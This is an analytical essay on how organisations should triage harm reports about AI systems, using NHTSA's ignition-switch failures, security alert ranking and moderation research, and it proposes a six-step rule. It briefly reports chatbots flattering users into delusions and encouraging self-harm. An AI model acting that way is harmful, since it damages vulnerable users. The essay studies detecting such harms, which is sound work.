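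Because bug bounties pay for reports, they attract exaggerated claims as well as reports of flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. Most people who could report a drug side effect or an abusive post earn nothing for doing so, and they don't report it. Reviewers of paid reports therefore need to check claims of severity, and anyone counting unpaid reports needs to estimate how many victims never report.

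Vaccination campaigns record doses, and OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT, but the editors of public incident databases seldom have exposure figures like these.

For triage, the most important difference between the cases is whether victims know they have been harmed. A computer crash is obvious to the user, but someone whose delusion a chatbot has confirmed does not know they have been harmed. Victims almost never report such harms, and no correction to the count will help, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Other people sometimes notice the harm. Wei and Heim cite an emergency department study in which reports from patients, families and hospital risk managers helped to identify new incidents, although staff reports identified the most. Otherwise, the organisation has to look for the harm itself by testing the product or checking a sample of its output.

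### When a rate misleads

Dividing complaints by the number of products in use corrects for exposure, but the resulting rate can still hide a rare and deadly fault. From 2003, General Motors sold cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position on the road, shutting down the engine and disabling the air bags. According to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, the company's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims by June 2015.

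The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had missed several chances to act. In September 2007 one of its screeners proposed investigating air bags that had failed to open in two of the models, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. An air bag investigator opposed an investigation because the two models drew air bag complaints at about the same rate as similar cars, and the agency declined to open one. In 2010 a screener suggested another look but dropped the idea because the complaint rate had fallen.

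The complaint rate was only part of the failure. Officials misunderstood when the air bags were supposed to open, and two employees who had reviewed a state trooper's report naming the ignition switch did not note the link. But a rate for all air bag complaints combines complaints from a new and deadly cause with complaints from ordinary causes, much as a count of all blood clots hid the unusual ones after AstraZeneca's vaccine. Screeners later set aside 11 complaints about front air bags in the recalled cars, in some cases because they saw "no actionable trend".

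Most complaints never reached those screeners. One employee looked at about 330 a day in roughly half his working time, or about 44 seconds each, and set aside nine in ten.

NHTSA now ranks possible defects by severity as well as frequency. Its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) includes a generic grid with five levels of each, and colors every combination green, yellow or red. Frequency is still measured as a rate. A fault that can kill without warning is yellow at the lowest frequency and red at all the others. Severity also depends on whether drivers can notice the fault, so one that can cause moderate injuries without warning ranks above one that can kill but gives the driver a clear sign. AI developers could likewise assign higher severity to harms that users are unlikely to notice.

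The agency also reads more of the complaints it receives. In 2019 it judged that 32,482 of 75,267, or 43%, needed further substantive review. The earlier figure of one in ten may not refer to the same stage of review, but the difference is large.

### A rule in six steps

The following rule combines methods from the eight cases. It is meant for an organisation that receives more reports than it can examine.

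1. Merge reports of the same failure, but keep the number of reports and the highest severity rating that any of them received.
2. Examine every report of an event on an always-escalate list at once, even if there is only one.
3. Rank the other failures by expected harm. Divide the number of reports by the reporting rate to estimate the number of victims, adjust for how many people will use the product before a fix, and multiply by severity.
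4. Test whether any group's share of the reports is much larger than its share of the users.
5. Watch the rates of common minor harms, and act when one passes a limit chosen in advance.
6. Reserve some staff time for a random sample of reports with low counts.

Keeping the count after merging duplicate reports preserves information about reporting rates as well as popularity, which a team loses if it deletes the duplicates. Liu and colleagues could estimate reporting rates in New York only because the city had logged repeated calls about the same tree.

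The always-escalate list should be short and describe events, not topics. A reviewer can check whether "the assistant recommended a dose that could kill" is true of a report, while "medical safety" would include thousands of complaints. In the form designed by Longpre and colleagues, an early question identifies reports of child sexual abuse material, and those reporters are directed to the appropriate authorities instead of the ordinary form.

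*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for failures of AI agents, with four levels adapted from a US military safety standard. A catastrophic failure stops automated processing at once. A critical one requires a person to review the result before anyone relies on it. Staff check marginal failures through periodic sampling, and negligible ones can wait or be left to software. The scheme assigns levels only to failures that the monitoring system detects.

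Exposure matters in the ranking because a fault may not have reached most of its victims yet. Two reports from a trial with 10,000 users can deserve more attention than 200 reports from 10 million users. If the company releases the trial product to all 10 million and people keep reporting at the same rate, the two reports will become 2,000.

The random sample helps a team estimate how many severe reports the rest of the rule misses. If a team sets aside 1,000 low-count reports a month, reads 50 at random and finds none that are severe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, or about 60 severe reports. After six months without finding one, the limit falls to 1%. A sample of this size will seldom catch any particular severe report, but finding even one would be a strong reason to read more.

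### Three faults under the rule

Over a year, the hypothetical AI assistant drew 2,000 reports for garbling tables (A), 5 for giving dangerous advice about medicine doses (B) and 200 for failing to recognise a dialect (C).

B goes to a reviewer as soon as the first report arrives. At five reports a year, the first takes about ten weeks on average to arrive, and by then about 20 people will have received the advice. No triage rule can shorten that wait, though a higher reporting rate or a direct test of the assistant's medical answers could.

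Expected harm puts C ahead of A. The table shows how the totals change when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | A | B | C | Order by expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | B, C, A |
| B's severity is 500, not 10,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 400,000 | C, A, B |
| C's severity is 2, not 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | B, A, C |
| Three of B's five reports are mistaken | 100,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | B and C tie, then A |
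| The team assumes a 2% reporting rate for all three | 100,000 | 2,500,000 | 100,000 | B, then A and C tie |

In every row, a reviewer would still look at B first, because dangerous dose advice is on the always-escalate list whatever its score. The severity points only affect how much work B gets after that.

The order of A and C is less certain because it depends on the reporting rate, as the last row shows. If the team doesn't know that speakers of the dialect report only a quarter as often as people with garbled tables, it will treat the two faults as equally harmful.

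The test for over-represented groups can still flag C. Suppose the assistant's other 9.8 million users send 196 complaints a year about speech recognition. Dialect speakers are 2% of users, but their 200 complaints would then make up about half of the total. With the settings used for the vaccine reports, the betting test would typically flag the group after about 18 complaints, which would take less than three weeks, if the company records its users' dialects.

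A ranks last at first, but it would overtake C if the chance of a garbled table rose from 1% to more than 4%. A limit of 2% would therefore give the team plenty of warning. The 2,000 complaints a year come to about 38 a week, and that number typically varies by about 6 by chance, so a doubling would be obvious within a week or two.

A limit on the failure rate isn't enough if use is growing quickly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Americans' conversations with chatbots seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. It estimates that the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Because the failure rate fell from 60% to about a third, a team that watched only the rate would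 have seen an improvement.

Both totals are probably too high, because they rely on OpenAI's scores for deliberately difficult test conversations. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning harm per use is falling while use grows, but their model gives that label a probability of only 59%. The example is still a good reason to set separate limits for the rate and the total.

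### Severity and volume on the same queue

Few studies have ranked the same reports by volume and by severity and compared the results. The best test comes from computer security. Freitas and colleagues asked security experts to review the full incident queues of 1,000 organisations and choose which incidents analysts should examine first. The experts judged urgency, possible damage and other factors without seeing how any method had ranked the incidents. The table shows how much of each method's top 5, 10 or 20 matched the experts' choices.

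| Order of the queue | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.7% | 9.5% | 18.9% |
| By time | 9.9% | 13.7% | 21.2% |
| Number of alerts | 37.1% | 46.7% | 59.4% |
| Highest severity | 53.1% | 52.1% | 54.1% |
| Microsoft's combined score | 89.2% | 92.8% | 96.9% |

Severity did better than volume at the very top of the queue, which matters most for a team with little time, but volume did better by the top 20. Severity labels are coarse, and security products apply them inconsistently, so they do not help much in choosing among dozens of incidents all labeled "high". Counting alerts did far better than chance, but it gave too much weight to noisy incidents of little importance.

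The combined score, which uses severity as only one of many signals, did much better than either. Part of its advantage comes from weights that Microsoft set by hand, and the experts who judged the queues may have shared the views behind those weights. A simpler version of the score without them still matched 79% of the experts' top ten.

This test used software-generated alerts, not complaints from people, so it doesn't show how well either method works when victims stay silent. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for reports of harm from AI systems. The AI triage schemes of 2025 and 2026, including the four-level scheme for agents and the eight criteria from Gomez and colleagues, offer ways to sort incidents but no evidence that they work better than a simple count.

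An AI company could run the comparison on its own records. *Wayback Machine* (2020) describes a tool that replays a software project's past bug reports so researchers can see what would have happened under different rules, such as taking the most severe bug first. A company that knows which old complaints turned out to be serious could replay its complaints the same way and measure how long the serious ones would have waited under each rule.

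### The price of false alarms

Anyone can write an alarming report, and a rule that favours severity encourages people to do so. Suppose users mark 1,000 reports as severe, 1% of them are real, and each takes two hours to examine. Finding the ten real cases will take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, or 200 hours per real case.

A quick first check greatly reduces the review time. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each report and dismisses 90% of the false ones, the first check takes 167 hours and reviewing the remaining 109 reports takes 218, or about 39 hours per real case. If the first check also wrongly dismisses two of the ten real cases, the time per real case found rises only to about 48 hours, but two severe failures go unexamined. The random sample should therefore include some dismissed reports.

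Whether 200 hours is too much depends on what else the staff could do. Suppose each of the assistant's three faults takes 40 hours to fix. For each hour of work, fixing A prevents 2,500 points of harm in the first year, and fixing C prevents 10,000. If finding B requires spending 200 hours on false alarms, the work on B prevents about 4,200 points an hour, less than half as much as the work on C. With the quick check, it prevents about 12,700, more than the work on C.

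The ranking should therefore account for review time. Meta's moderation system already does, along with a post's predicted views and severity, according to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024).

Better evidence also reduces the work needed to find a signal. In the vigiRank test by Caster and colleagues, the reduction was largest at the second stage, where experts study a drug–event pair in depth. One in three of those studies led to a signal, compared with one in eleven in the earlier period, although the score may not explain all of the improvement.

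Deliberately false reports need other defences. A report about an event on the always-escalate list should trigger only a prompt examination. If one alarming claim could remove a post or send the police to someone's home, people could use false reports against others, as the bloggers did when they flagged pro-Muslim videos as terrorism. Staff should confirm the category during the first check instead of accepting the reporter's choice.

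A team could also give less priority to people who have sent many false reports, but this is risky. The investigators who reported the post in Myanmar were right four times and were rejected each time, so a system that tracked their record would have given their later reports less priority.

### Who sets the scale

Severity ratings depend on who makes them. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (2021) compared several ratings of the same 2,455 security flaws. The rating on the bug tracker Bugzilla was lower than the one in Mozilla's security advisory in 74% of cases, and lower than the one in the US government's vulnerability database in 48%. The people rating flaws on Bugzilla may have lacked the information or expertise to judge them, or paid little attention to the rating.

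In interviews for *Managing Human-Centric Software Defects* (2024), developers said that users usually rate a fault's severity while the team sets its priority. One said that a fault in a payment system would get high priority even if the user had marked it as minor. That is sensible, but another described managers who weighed a fault's effect on revenue and the company's image. A harm that affected neither could be given low priority.

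Expert ratings are a common alternative. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts, including AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists, to rate AI risks on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Each expert divided 100 points among the levels instead of choosing one. This method suits rare failures. If an expert gives 90 points to a level worth 10 units of harm and 10 points to a level worth 10,000, the average is 1,009 units. That is about 100 times the value of the most likely level, a difference that a single label would hide.

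The study's participants were chosen for their knowledge of AI harms, and people who have suffered those harms might rate them differently. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that any severity scale treats very different harms as comparable, and that deaths and property damage fit such scales more easily than harms that are diffuse or fall mostly on marginalised groups. They offer their framework to inform the decisions of legitimate authorities, not to replace them.

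The staff who manage the queue should not set the scale alone, because a scale that rates most things as minor makes their work easier. An organisation could publish its scale with worked examples and ask people from the affected groups to rate the same examples. If speakers of the dialect rated their problem at 50 points and the organisation rated it at 2, the organisation would at least have to explain the difference.

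Disagreement about severity is not a good reason to fall back on counting. A count is also a severity scale, and hardly anybody would defend one that gives a garbled table and an overdose one point each.

### Many small harms against one grave harm

Expected harm is a sum, so enough small harms can outrank a grave one. On the assistant's scale, 10,000 garbled tables are as bad as one case of dangerous dose advice. Some people reject such trade-offs altogether, arguing that nobody with a garbled table suffers anything like a poisoning, however many others have the same complaint.

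The usual reply is that people accept small risks of death for convenience all the time, for example when they drive to a shop they could have walked to. A rule that never let small benefits outweigh a grave risk would forbid this. It would also commit an organisation to spending its last hour of staff time on the remotest possibility of a death while millions of people put up with a fault that takes an afternoon to fix.

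NHTSA's grid is closer to the first view, because a fault that causes only minor injuries never turns red, however common it is. The six-step rule falls between the two views. Staff always look at grave harms first, but after that they prioritise by total harm, so small harms can take up most of their time. An organisation that thinks this gives small harms too much weight can raise the severity points for death, which makes explicit how many garbled tables it treats as equal to one death.

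Small harms also matter more when they fall on the same person. A thousand flattering replies spread across a thousand users are a nuisance, but the same number sent to one user over six months might feed a delusion or end a marriage. That should count as one grave harm, and a team that scores each reply separately will miss it.

Adding up harms without weights is worse than either position. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) describes reducing the number of views of rule-breaking posts as a typical aim of content moderation. Under that measure, a view of a mild insult counts as much as a view of a call to violence.

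### Votes and users' say

Votes also let users influence what a company fixes. Dai and colleagues defend taking users' reports seriously by comparing them to citizens' objections in a democracy. Citizens must be able to object to what a government does in office, they write, because consent isn't given once and for all. People affected by a powerful AI system should likewise be able to object after its release, and the company should have to listen. A severity scale written by experts could take that power away, particularly if it rates what users care about as trivial.

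Reports from users also have practical value because experts can't think of everything. According to *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), some volunteer moderators on Reddit handle users' reports before posts caught by automatic filters because they think users' reports are more likely to reflect real concerns. For faults like garbled tables, where users know exactly what went wrong and how much it bothers them, a count of complaints is probably the best guide.

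But relying on numbers favors the largest groups and the most shareable problems. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's sycophancy quickly partly because it affected almost everyone and produced funny or outrageous posts that spread on Twitter. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives and partners who had developed severe "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with the chatbot. National magazines covered these accounts, but no comparably quick response followed. The problem was harder to fix, and a few long personal stories were less persuasive than thousands of similar complaints.

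Answering each complaint separately doesn't solve this. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the banks concerned, which have to reply to each customer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from the complaints taken together.

Under the six-step rule, users would keep some influence because more reports would still raise a failure's estimated number of victims, and small groups would gain some through the test for over-representation. Neither would give them a say over the severity points. A company could give users that say by publishing the number of reports beside each severity rating and letting them dispute the rating. A dispute with new facts about the harm would count for more than another vote, and one person could bring it.
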